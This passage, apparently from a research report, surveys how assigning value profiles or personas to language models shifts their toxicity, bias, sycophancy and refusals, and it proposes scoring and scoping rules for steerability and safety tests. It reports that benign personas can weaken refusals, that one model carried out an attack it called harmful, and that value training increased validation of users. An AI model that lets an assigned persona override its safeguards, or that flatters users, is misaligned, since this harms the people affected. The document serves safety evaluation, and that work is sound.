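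A steerability test could borrow the institute's two-part design. The tester would assign a value to two copies of the model, then ask one what a person with that value should do. The other would get a simulated task with tools, in which the value favors one course of action but the task doesn't mention the value. For benevolence, the task might be to cut a company's costs, with one option that quietly harms a colleague. Repeating both parts with a prompt that rejects benevolence would show how much the assigned value changes the model's answers and its actions. If the answers change but the actions don't, the assigned value has affected only what the model says.

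### What a benign score supports

A model that scores well on harmless perspectives can follow conditions similar to those in the test, when it gives the same kind of answer. The score also supports a cautious guess about harmful perspectives. In Kim and colleagues' study, all eight models that shifted clearly toward assigned values also shifted at least moderately when the prompt told them to reject values, so a high-scoring model from that generation would probably have expressed some unpleasant views on request. Gemma's refusals suggest that this guess is less reliable for newer models or for openly cruel roles.

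When a model scores well on a benign target but poorly on a harmful one, the good score shows that it can leave its default role, so a safeguard becomes a more likely reason for the poor score. A poor score on the harmful target is not reassuring if the benign score is also poor, because the model may just be bad at playing roles.

Neither score reliably predicts what a model will do. Gemma 3 took on some of the evil persona's tone but refused to help with anything harmful, whereas Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and still carried it out. To find out whether an assigned value makes a model more dangerous, an evaluator has to put that value in the prompt and observe how the model acts.

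## How adopting ordinary values affects safety

Assigning a model an acceptable value can also make it less safe. For example, a user whose profile gives priority to pleasure might ask for help faking an insurance claim. The profile has nothing to do with insurance, but it may still affect whether the model refuses. Ordinary profiles can change how models respond to unrelated requests, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that they usually make models less safe, because whether safety improves or worsens depends on the profile, the model and how the profile is assigned.

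### Llama 2 with 154 value profiles

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on 154 profiles of Schwartz's ten values. Each profile rates every value from 1 (not important at all) to 6 (very important). Fourteen are artificial extremes that give a 6 to one value or one group of neighboring values and a 1 to everything else. The other 140 belong to real respondents in the European Social Survey. The researchers picked the ten people closest to each extreme, so they aren't typical of the survey.

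The researchers first trained each copy to write arguments on social issues in line with its profile, then to state how much it agreed with statements about values. For comparison, they put the profiles in the original model's prompt with the instruction to "become this person".

In the toxicity test, each model continued each of 3,000 toxic openings ten times. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on an automated toxicity scale from 0 to 1. In the bias test, the models completed 17,700 sentences about people from socially disfavored groups, and a classifier counted the negative completions.

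| Llama-2 7B | Toxicity probability | Negative statements about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Trained on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |

Assigning values by prompt left toxicity almost unchanged but more than doubled the negative statements, so a tester who checked only toxicity would have concluded that the profiles were harmless. These results are more relevant to most steerability tests than the 30.9% figure, because those tests also assign values by prompt.

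It isn't clear that the values caused either increase. Training on dialogue summaries has nothing to do with values, yet it raised negative statements the most. The prompt also told the model to play a person as well as giving that person values, and role-play alone may matter, as it did when Deshpande and colleagues gave ChatGPT the persona "a normal person". A role-play prompt with the same rating for every value would help separate the two effects. Some of the statements that the classifier counted as negative are also mild, such as one about a grandmother known for her eccentricity.

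Choi and colleagues argue that the trained models are more toxic because they express their assigned values. The training arguments were rarely toxic, with five of more than 8,000 samples scoring above 0.5 for toxicity and none above 0.7. But training on arguments about controversial issues could instead teach a model to write like someone in an online dispute. In one published example, a model with a self-direction profile turned a sentence about a band into a forum comment with swearing, which has no obvious connection to valuing independent thought. Training on the same arguments without matching them to a profile would test this second explanation.

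The prompting result doesn't seem to be limited to Llama 2. Choi and colleagues repeated the bias test with 56 profiles on Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger model. The unmodified model made negative statements 16.8% of the time. The rate was 18.0% after training and 23.8% with a profile in the prompt, so prompting had a bigger effect than training on this model.

### Which values went with which risks

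Choi and colleagues also gave the 154 trained models harmful requests from two benchmarks with 25 risk categories between them. They then used regression to estimate how the share of harmful answers changed with the strength of each value. These are the main associations they discuss:

| Stronger value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
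| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | | Tailored financial advice |

The researchers explain many of these results with findings from psychology. For hedonism, they cite studies that link the value to delinquency and rejection of legal norms. For power, they suggest that insulting others can assert dominance. That doesn't explain why the same models helped less with violence, so they point to the training data, where arguments about power often include the claim that violence must be prevented. They attribute stimulation's link to fewer illegal answers to a debate about entrapment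 in the same data. For conformity, they cite a study that found little association with political activism, roughly the opposite of their result. They admit that universalism's link to deception is hard to explain.

These explanations came after the results, and together they could account for a link in either direction. Predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence. Some links could also be due to chance. Ten values and 25 categories make 250 pairs, so about 12 would pass an uncorrected 5% significance test even if values had no effect.

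The profiles are also less ordinary than they sound. The extreme hedonism profile rates benevolence and universalism at 1, so it describes someone who gives no importance to other people's welfare. Some of the harm associated with hedonism may come from this indifference. Regression can only partly separate the effects of hedonism and indifference, because the real respondents were chosen for their similarity to the extreme profiles.

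A second experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. For the three categories with the strongest positive links, the researchers told the models to disregard the linked value. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, this lowered the average score for sexual content from 4.10 to 2.45, for deception from 3.43 to 2.69 and for political campaigning from 3.50 to 2.65. The untouched model's scores also fell, but only by 0.1 to 0.4. The experiment lacked a control in which the models were told to disregard an unrelated value, which matters because any such instruction might signal that something is wrong with the request.

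The starting scores in this experiment are also surprising. Before the extra instruction, the value-trained models were slightly *less* harmful than the untouched model in all three categories:

| Category | Untouched model | Models trained toward the linked value |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (self-direction) | 4.31 | 4.10 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.94 | 3.50 |

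So value training made Llama 2 more toxic when it continued a text, but no more helpful with these harmful requests. The original model already had few safeguards, since it gave the most harmful possible answer to 40% to 65% of the requests, depending on the category.

### Values chosen for an assistant

Training a model toward desirable values can make it refuse more harmful requests. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied 15 values, including honesty, empathy, privacy and creativity, as well as deception and violence. They used eight versions of three open models: Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo. For each value, they collected pairs of chatbot replies in which only one expressed it, and rewarded the model for preferring that reply. They also tried using a system prompt to instruct the model to express the value, and combining the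 two methods.

The table shows how often replies expressed the assigned value, as the range across three models of each type:

| Models | No value assigned | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.7–2.8% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

For the instruction-tuned models, which are the kind people normally use, the prompt did most of the work.

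Arora and colleagues then gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Refusals rose with empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell with violence and deception. They fell most with creativity, which few evaluators would think to exclude. The researchers chart these changes only for prompting and training combined, averaged over all eight models, and don't give separate figures for each value and method. We therefore can't tell from their results how much a prompt alone changes refusals.

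A model's safety can change even if it rarely expresses the value it was assigned. Violence appeared in only about 3% of replies from the models assigned that value, yet those models still refused less often. Scores on general knowledge and math barely changed for any value, so an ordinary capability test would not have detected the effect either.

Training on each of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more validating on a benchmark of humanlike behavior. Arora and colleagues interpret this as a rise in sycophancy. This is plausible, but validation here means affirming a user's feelings and opinions as legitimate, which is sometimes appropriate. A direct test would check whether the models agree with users who are wrong. Since the change occurred with every value, training on chatbot replies in general may have caused it. Training on a random sample of the same pairs would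 test this.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies assigned different kinds of values. Schwartz's values describe what a person wants from life, while most of Arora and colleagues' values describe how a good assistant behaves. Unsurprisingly, a model trained toward legality refuses more requests for help with crimes. Some of its training pairs came from safety datasets, where the reply that expresses legality may often be the one that declines a harmful request. Choi and colleagues trained their models on arguments about social issues, with no examples of an assistant declining a request.

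The two studies also measured different things. Choi and colleagues' main figures are for toxic continuations and negative sentences about groups, while Arora and colleagues counted refusals. Their results on harmful requests are closer than their abstracts suggest, given that Choi and colleagues' value-trained models had lower starting scores.

Prompting may have left Llama 2's toxicity unchanged because the model hardly responded to the prompt. Choi and colleagues' "vanilla" Llama 2 appears to be a base model, and Arora and colleagues found that base models hardly respond to a prompted value. If that is the reason, the 17.7% is little reassurance about chat models.

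### Ordinary personalities in prompts

A personality description in the prompt can alone change a chat model's safety considerably. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, wrote descriptions of about 50 words that set traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness to high, moderate or low. With no description, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of harmful requests. The figure rose to 41.4% when the prompt described someone low in conscientiousness and moderate in everything else, although such a person is careless rather than malicious. With a conscientious and agreeable personality, it was 3.8%.

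The riskiest descriptions were broadly the same in all four chat models compared, and correlations between the models' rankings were between 0.71 and 0.96. The descriptions used extreme versions of the traits, so milder versions may have smaller effects.

Safety also depended on how the personality was presented to the model. Adding five harmless sample dialogues in the same personality to a short description cut Gemma 3 27B's average rate of unsafe answers from 31.6% to 2.8%, but Qwen3.5 9B's only from 25.2% to 22.5%. A safety result for a short description may therefore not hold once a tester adds examples.

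Prompted traits can also improve safety. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three models in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* and found that adjusting the levels of several traits reduced both bias and toxicity.

### Side effects of steering a model's internals

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered the internal activations of three small models, with the aim of changing refusals, hallucination or bias. They didn't steer toward human values, but they measured side effects more broadly than the studies above, across 18 datasets on topics from flattery to political views. Their "entanglement" score is

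$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the area that the researchers meant to change.

Social behaviors such as flattery suffered the most, with declines of up to 76%, while reasoning hardly changed. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Removing refusals made Llama 3.1 8B much worse on a test of toxic statements about groups but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, so weakening a safeguard doesn't damage every other kind of safety.

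These figures don't carry over to prompting. Li and colleagues assigned the same personalities by prompting and by internal steering. With the conscientious and agreeable personality, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when prompted and 81.8% when steered internally. On Gemma 3 27B, prompting was riskier on average. The practice of measuring many behaviors that nobody tried to change does carry over. A safety test should also keep the direction of each change, because squaring the differences makes a 10-point improvement count the same as a 10-point decline.

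### A repeated safety battery

The practical test is to give a model the same safety questions with no profile and then under each assigned profile. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, did something close to this with three small open models and 15 system prompts, which included adversarial roles, benign roles and personality traits. Let $r(x,\tau)$ be 1 if the model refuses request $x$ under prompt $\tau$ and 0 if it complies, let $\tau_0$ mean no assigned trait, and let $R(\tau)$ be the refusal rate over a set of requests $D$. For a set of prompts $T$, Cao defines

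$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau \in T} |R(\tau) - R(\tau_0)|, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|D||T|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{\tau \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x,\tau) \neq r(x,\tau_0)\right].$$

The flip rate detects changes that cancel out in the average. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests by default. Under a profile, it answers 8 of those 90 and refuses 8 of the other 10. The deviation is 0, but the flip rate is 16%.

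| Model | Harmful requests: deviation / flip rate | Harmless requests: deviation / flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.4 / 12.4% | 6.9 / 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.5 / 9.1% | 13.1 / 21.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 12.7 / 18.1% | 11.8 / 20.3% |

These averages include the adversarial roles, so they overstate the effect of ordinary ones, but Cao found that benign roles and personality traits also shifted refusals. Most of the prompts moved the models' internal representations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones, which may be why a benign role can weaken a refusal.

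Safety tests for value profiles should use requests whose proper answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, such as a request for a phishing email. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a profile can make a model refuse too much. The tests should measure more than refusals, which would miss the negative statements that Choi and colleagues found and the validation that Arora and colleagues found. Two controls would help interpret the results: a role-play prompt with a neutral profile, and a second run with no profile to show how many answers change by chance.

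A battery of a few hundred requests can be enough. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) used two benchmarks of 400 harmful prompts each and one of 79, and computed confidence intervals from 1,000 random resamples. Comparing a model's answers to each request with and without a profile gives a more precise estimate from the same number of requests. Suppose a model refuses 360 of 400 requests by default, and a profile makes it answer 20 of those and refuse 4 that it had answered. Its refusal rate falls by 4 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Pairing the answers reduces the margin to about 2.4 points. When a tester tries many profiles, some will look bad by chance, so the worst ones need a second test on new requests.

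*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with a persona initially answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than models without a persona. As conversations went on, their responses to harmful requests moved back toward those of models without a persona, but refusals of harmless requests increased in some dialogues. Safety tests should therefore run both early and late in a conversation.

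Some systems choose which values to apply to each request, so testers have to run the safety battery through the whole system. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built one and evaluated it with 152 profiles from a US survey. For each question, it selects the two relevant values that the user holds most strongly, and its prompt can also name relevant values that the user considers unimportant. If a dangerous request involves security and the user ranks security low, the system may prompt the model to give safety less weight. Poole and Jahanbakhsh score replies for value alignment and logical quality, and a safety battery could use the same profiles.

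The tester should report the battery's results next to the model's fidelity to each profile, because a model that ignores every profile will have a flip rate near zero.

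## Which value settings to leave out, and how to score them

Anyone who builds a steerability test has to decide which perspectives a model should get credit for adopting. Sorensen and colleagues favor some limits and suggest that test builders may want to disallow hate speech, for example. But they warn that choosing the limits can be as subjective or arbitrary as deciding which answers to a question are "reasonable".

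A setting is out of scope if an evaluator decides not to reward it. The task is the most useful guide to scope, because predicting how many people hold a hateful view is very different from acting on it. Evaluators should still report results for out-of-scope settings as a separate score, since a single average can rank the least careful model first.

Three invented cases help to test the possible criteria:

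- **Traditional family:** a religious group holds that fathers should provide for the household and mothers should raise the children.
- **Hostile view:** in one region, 40% of residents say they wouldn't want members of a certain ethnic minority as neighbors.
- **Power first:** a profile gives power a 6 out of 6 for importance, and gives benevolence and universalism a 1.

### The content of the view

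An evaluator could exclude any setting that denies other people equal standing or approves of harming them. This excludes the hostile view but allows the traditional view of the family as worded above, since a couple can choose to live that way without wronging anyone. The rule would probably also exclude "employers should prefer men when jobs are scarce", which some members of the same group may believe. A content rule therefore works better on specific statements than on group labels, which cover many beliefs.

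The power profile is harder to judge. Some people do put power first, and a simulated population without them would be kinder than the real one. Someone can also care little about other people's welfare without wanting to hurt them. A prompt to *reject* other people's welfare goes further, and there is less reason to include it.

If an evaluator judges by content alone and removes the hostile view altogether, the test can't show whether a model can accurately estimate how common the prejudice is. Someone studying housing discrimination might need that estimate.

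### The number of people who hold it

Sorensen and colleagues suggest determining which answers to a question are reasonable by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. An evaluator could decide which perspectives to include in the same way, which looks more neutral than judging their content.

A 10% minimum gives the wrong result for two of the three cases. The hostile view is in scope because 40% of the region holds it. The religious group's view of the family is out of scope if the group makes up 2% of the population and few others share the view. The results also depend on whom the evaluator polls, since a view can be rare in one country and common in another. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the problem with popular but harmful opinions and allow extra restrictions on grounds such as safety. But applying those restrictions requires judging the content of views, which counting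 was supposed to avoid.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more careful way to identify extreme views. It represents a population's preferences with a set of reward functions, each of which ranks possible replies as one kind of person might. One use it suggests is to train a model on each function and let users choose the one that suits them, which is a form of steerable pluralism.

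To find extreme members of the set, they give each reward function $r$ a disagreement score $\Phi(r)$. This is the probability that $r$ and a randomly chosen person prefer different replies, given a random pair. The function is an outlier if

$$\Phi(r) > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + \gamma,$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score that any function could achieve, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how lenient the rule is. Including $\Phi_{\min}$ makes allowance for populations that disagree a lot.

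Halpern and colleagues prove that the set can still represent people's preferences fairly well without its outliers, but their guarantee requires a lenient cutoff. Suppose that, before the outliers are removed, the set matches the share of people who prefer each reply with a root-mean-square error of at most 1 percentage point. To guarantee an error of at most 11 points afterward, the cutoff has to be $11\,\Phi_{\min} + 0.12$, where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the probability that the most mainstream function disagrees with a random person. If that probability is 10%, the cutoff is 1.22. No function's probability of disagreement can exceed 1, so the rule removes nothing. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a stricter cutoff might do little damage in practice.

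A more serious problem for our purpose is that the score measures how often a view differs from other people's, regardless of how much harm it could do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of replies concern the ethnic minority, and people agree about nearly everything. A reward function that is hostile to the minority but otherwise conventional would have a disagreement score of about 0.02. A function that always prefers the shorter reply might score 0.5, so the rule would remove this harmless function long before the hostile one.

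### The task

The same perspective can be acceptable for one task and unacceptable for another. The table gives one reasonable way to classify the three cases:

| Case | Predict a survey answer | Argue for the view | Act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional family | In scope | In scope | In scope when planning the user's own household, out of scope when screening job applicants |
| Hostile view | In scope | Out of scope for propaganda, debatable for fiction or debate practice | Out of scope |
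| Power first | In scope | In scope, for example for a character in a novel | Out of scope when other people bear the cost |

Predictions are the easiest to allow because they have a factual answer. If 40% of residents reject a minority group as neighbors and a model estimates 5%, the model is wrong, even if its answer sounds more pleasant. Whether to allow arguments is less clear because their effect depends on who reads them and why. A model's actions can affect people who never agreed to the role-play.

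This criterion is weakest where predicting a view is hard to separate from arguing for it. "Answer as a resident who dislikes this minority" nominally asks for a simulation, but the reply could be a paragraph of abuse that someone could use. Testers can avoid this by asking for percentages instead. The models tested by Meister and colleagues also got percentages right more often than simulated answers.

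Accurate predictions can also enable harm, for example by helping a campaign find where hostility is strongest. Kim and colleagues prohibit using their framework for political manipulation, surveillance or promoting harmful content. Such a ban seems a better response to misuse than excluding true statements about public opinion, especially when they are already published in the survey.

### Developers' published limits

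An evaluator could instead adopt the limits that a model's developer has set. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave each instruction a level of authority, and neither developers nor users could override "platform" rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) keeps this structure but calls such rules "root" or "system" level.

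These hard rules mostly forbid behavior that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the order of authority. Almost everything else is a default that users or developers can change, including tone, format and "even point-of-view within safety boundaries".

OpenAI's examples suggest it wants the hard limits to be narrow. A model should refuse to help make a bomb, but it should usually insult a user who asks for a roast, despite a default rule against abuse. It should also help write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification.

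The traditional view of the family is clearly in scope under these rules, except where acting on it would break the law. A model could also speak as the power-first person, but it couldn't physically harm anyone on that person's behalf. It is less clear whether the hostile view is in scope. A user who asks to be insulted is waiving a protection for themselves, but that doesn't mean they can waive it for a minority. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, lists avoiding extremist content among OpenAI's explicit safety constraints. So whether a model may argue for the hostile view could depend on how extreme the argument is.

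OpenAI also distinguishes between asking for a perspective and hinting at one. Users can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want a model's factual stance to change without the user noticing. By that rule, a tester should give a model credit for shifting its answer after "answer as a Republican" but count a change in its factual claims after "I'm a Republican" as an error.

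*SpecEval* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, trained its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless, using a "constitution" of behavioral principles. These principles are broad, so a tester has more to interpret. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether a speech in favor of the hostile view is harmless if the user needs it for a history lesson.

The main objection to using developers' limits is that each developer would decide how its own model is tested. A company that prohibited every controversial role could get a perfect score for refusing them all. Models from different developers would also have different lists of permitted perspectives, so their scores wouldn't be comparable.

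The published rules may not describe the current model either. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior it expects its models to reach within about three months, and says they don't yet fully follow it. Developers' limits are therefore more useful for checking whether a model behaves as promised, as *SpecEval* and OpenAI's Model Spec Evals do. To compare models, we need one list that applies to all of them.

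### A US proposal on undisclosed steering

Governments may also restrict how companies steer their models. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement on the subject, and its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment. The FTC (2026) argues that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives.

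The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and gives no effective date. The comment period closed on July 31. In early September, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the FTC had not finalized the statement or said when it might.

The FTC's proposal is about steering that a company hides from its users, whereas a steerability test assigns a perspective openly. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC believes that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy and carry out requests faithfully. A model that answers as a Marxist because the user asked it to seems to meet that expectation.

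Refusals could be more of a problem. The FTC's examples of steering include avoiding controversial topics and trying to limit legal exposure. If a company quietly trained its model to decline to adopt the traditional view of the family, the FTC might object.

The company could reduce that risk by telling users. An extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. But the company would have to make clear that it was putting other objectives ahead of what consumers asked for or would expect. National Law Review adds that a notice buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

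The FTC does accept some limits. SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* reports that the agency doesn't think consumers expect content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, such as child pornography, and that it doesn't plan to ban limits that prevent cyberattacks. Neither exception obviously covers the hostile view, because US law protects much hateful speech. A developer could still decline to argue for that view, but under the proposal it might be safer if the developer said so publicly.

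Enforcement would be difficult. PYMNTS points out that AI systems give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test to tell an honest mistake from deliberate steering. Repeated tests with no assigned perspective could show that a model leans in one direction, but not whether its developer intended this.

### Choosing the scope

Evaluators should consider the task first when deciding which value settings to leave out. They can include almost every perspective in prediction tasks, and judge arguments and actions by their content. The number of people who hold a view can help evaluators decide how many profiles of each kind to include, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether the view is acceptable. They can use developers' rules to see where to expect a model to refuse.

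Evaluators should classify each value setting together with a task, such as "power first, negotiating a salary" or "power first, deciding whom to lay off". They should do this before they see any results. Otherwise they might be tempted to exclude a pair because a favorite model handled it badly.

### Twenty profiles and three models

Suppose a test has models argue for the views in 20 profiles, 15 in scope and 5 out of scope. Model A adopts all 20. Model B adopts the 15 in scope and declines the other 5. Model C adopts 10 of the in-scope profiles and declines the other 5, along with the 5 out of scope.

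B does what the evaluator wants, while A will play anyone and C is too cautious. Whether the results show this depends on the scoring:

| Scoring | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 20 profiles adopted | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Out-of-scope profiles dropped | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Declining an out-of-scope profile counts as success | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Separate score: in-scope profiles adopted | 100% | 100% | 67% |
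| Separate score: out-of-scope profiles declined | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The simple average ranks A first because it counts every refusal as a failure. Dropping the five out-of-scope profiles removes this penalty, but A and B then tie, so a developer could weaken B until it behaved like A without lowering B's score.

If refusals count as successes, B ranks first, but A and C tie at 75% even though they make opposite mistakes. The two separate scores distinguish all three models and show what each one gets wrong.

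Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally for reporting objectives separately. They point out that developers often combine helpfulness and harmlessness without stating how they weigh one against the other, and say that a benchmark should report every objective and state how it combines any of them. They call one model a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B is a Pareto improvement on both A and C. Neither A nor C is a Pareto improvement on the other, so ranking those two requires deciding which mistake is worse.

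To see how a combined score hides that decision, let $s$ be the share of in-scope profiles that a model adopts and $d$ the share of out-of-scope profiles that it declines. With a weight $w$ on adoption, the combined score is

$$ws + (1-w)d.$$

Model A scores $w$, and Model C scores $\frac{2}{3}w + (1-w) = 1 - \frac{1}{3}w$. A beats C only if $w$ is greater than 0.75. When the tester averages over the profiles and counts refusals as successes, $w$ is the share of profiles that are in scope, which is 15/20 = 0.75, so A and C tie.

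If the tester adds five more out-of-scope profiles and the models treat them as they did the others, $w$ falls to 0.6. C then scores 80% and A scores 60%, although neither model has changed. Anyone who wants a single ranking should choose the weight deliberately instead of letting it depend on the number of profiles.

Five out-of-scope profiles are also too few for a reliable estimate. A model that declined such profiles only 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of declining all five. B's perfect score therefore rules out that it adopts harmful perspectives most of the time, but it could still adopt them often.

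### What counts as declining

A model can also fail to adopt a profile because it is bad at role-play, as in some tests of negative steering. Testers should therefore sort replies into at least three groups: adopted, declined and failed.

A good response may also decline only part of a request. A model asked to explain and defend the hostile view might describe what supporters believe and estimate how many there are, but refuse to write a recruitment speech. If only the speech is out of scope, the tester should score the description for fidelity and score the refusal separately.

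Refusing an in-scope profile is a failure, but a different one from answering badly. Suppose C adopts ten of 15 in-scope profiles and its answers average 0.9 for fidelity on a scale from 0 to 1, while another model answers for all 15 and averages 0.8. Averaging only the answers makes C look better, perhaps because it refused the hardest profiles. Counting its refusals as zero lowers C's average to 0.6, which makes its answers look worse than they are. The clearest report states both that C answered for 67% of the in-scope profiles and that those answers had an average fidelity of 0.9.

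Kim and colleagues come close to separate reporting by counting refusals on their own, but their main measure of steerability treats movement against benevolence the same as movement toward it. They acknowledge in their impact statement that people could use steering to amplify harmful ideologies. Separate steering scores for in-scope and out-of-scope settings would show that risk in the results.

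### What dropping a setting hides

Dropping out-of-scope settings removes the part of the test that matters most for safety. If a new version of a model starts to adopt cruel perspectives that the previous version declined, its steerability score won't change.

Existing safety benchmarks cover only some harmful behavior. The repeated safety battery described earlier combines ordinary profiles with harmful requests. An out-of-scope setting can combine a harmful profile with an ordinary request, such as advice on dividing an inheritance, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

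A better argument for dropping these settings is that publishing them could help people misuse a model. For example, extremists could use a table showing which model most readily plays an extremist to choose one. The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria and the overall refusal rates but withholding the most harmful prompts and replies. Readers still learn more this way than if the settings were left out of the test. Since outsiders can't fully check the results, the evaluator should let independent researchers see the withheld material.

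### The evaluator's politics

An evaluator who excludes some perspectives may also exclude the views of political opponents. The dispute over the FTC's proposal shows that people can disagree about which limits are ideological. The FTC says that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into changing their outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. The original law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating, but the state replaced its main requirements with disclosure rules in 2026.

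Critics make a similar charge against the FTC. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. An opinion piece in The New Republic (2026) asks who decides what "ideological" means. It points out that the FTC mentions Elon Musk's company xAI only in a footnote on how AI companies advertise accuracy, even though xAI's chatbot Grok had searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. The article is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its question applies to any evaluator who lists unacceptable values.

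OpenAI gives a related reason for having few hard rules. It says that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Keeping every setting in scope is also a value judgment, because it means rewarding a model for promoting hatred of a minority. Evaluators can make their judgments easier to challenge, for example by checking that they would make the same decision with the groups reversed. If hostility toward Muslims is out of scope, equally strong hostility toward Christians should be too, for the same task. If evaluators allow a left-wing defense of state power, they should allow a comparable right-wing one.

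The evaluator could also let other people help decide which values to leave out. Sorensen and colleagues describe benchmarks that model a jury of people and combine their judgments, with rules that range from taking the average to considering only the least satisfied juror. Suppose three equally large groups vote on excluding the traditional view of the family, and 80%, 80% and 5% are in favor. The average is 55%, so a simple majority vote would exclude it, against the wishes of nearly everyone in the third group. Requiring a majority in every group would keep it in the evaluation.

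But that rule gives each group a veto, so a group whose members mostly share the hostile view could keep it in scope too. A jury can stop one evaluator's opinions from deciding everything, but someone still has to choose the jurors and the voting rule.

The most practical safeguard is to publish the result for each profile, with a neutral description where the prompt itself is too harmful to release. Readers who disagree with the list can then recalculate the scores. Suppose a reader thinks that two of the five excluded profiles are legitimate conservative views. There are now 17 profiles in scope and 3 out of scope:

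| Model | In-scope profiles adopted | Out-of-scope profiles declined |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 17 (100%) | 0 of 3 |
| B | 15 of 17 (88%) | 3 of 3 |
| C | 10 of 17 (59%) | 3 of 3 |

Model B still does better than Model C, but it is no longer a Pareto improvement on Model A because it declined two profiles that this reader considers legitimate. Model A still adopts all three profiles that both the reader and the evaluator would exclude.
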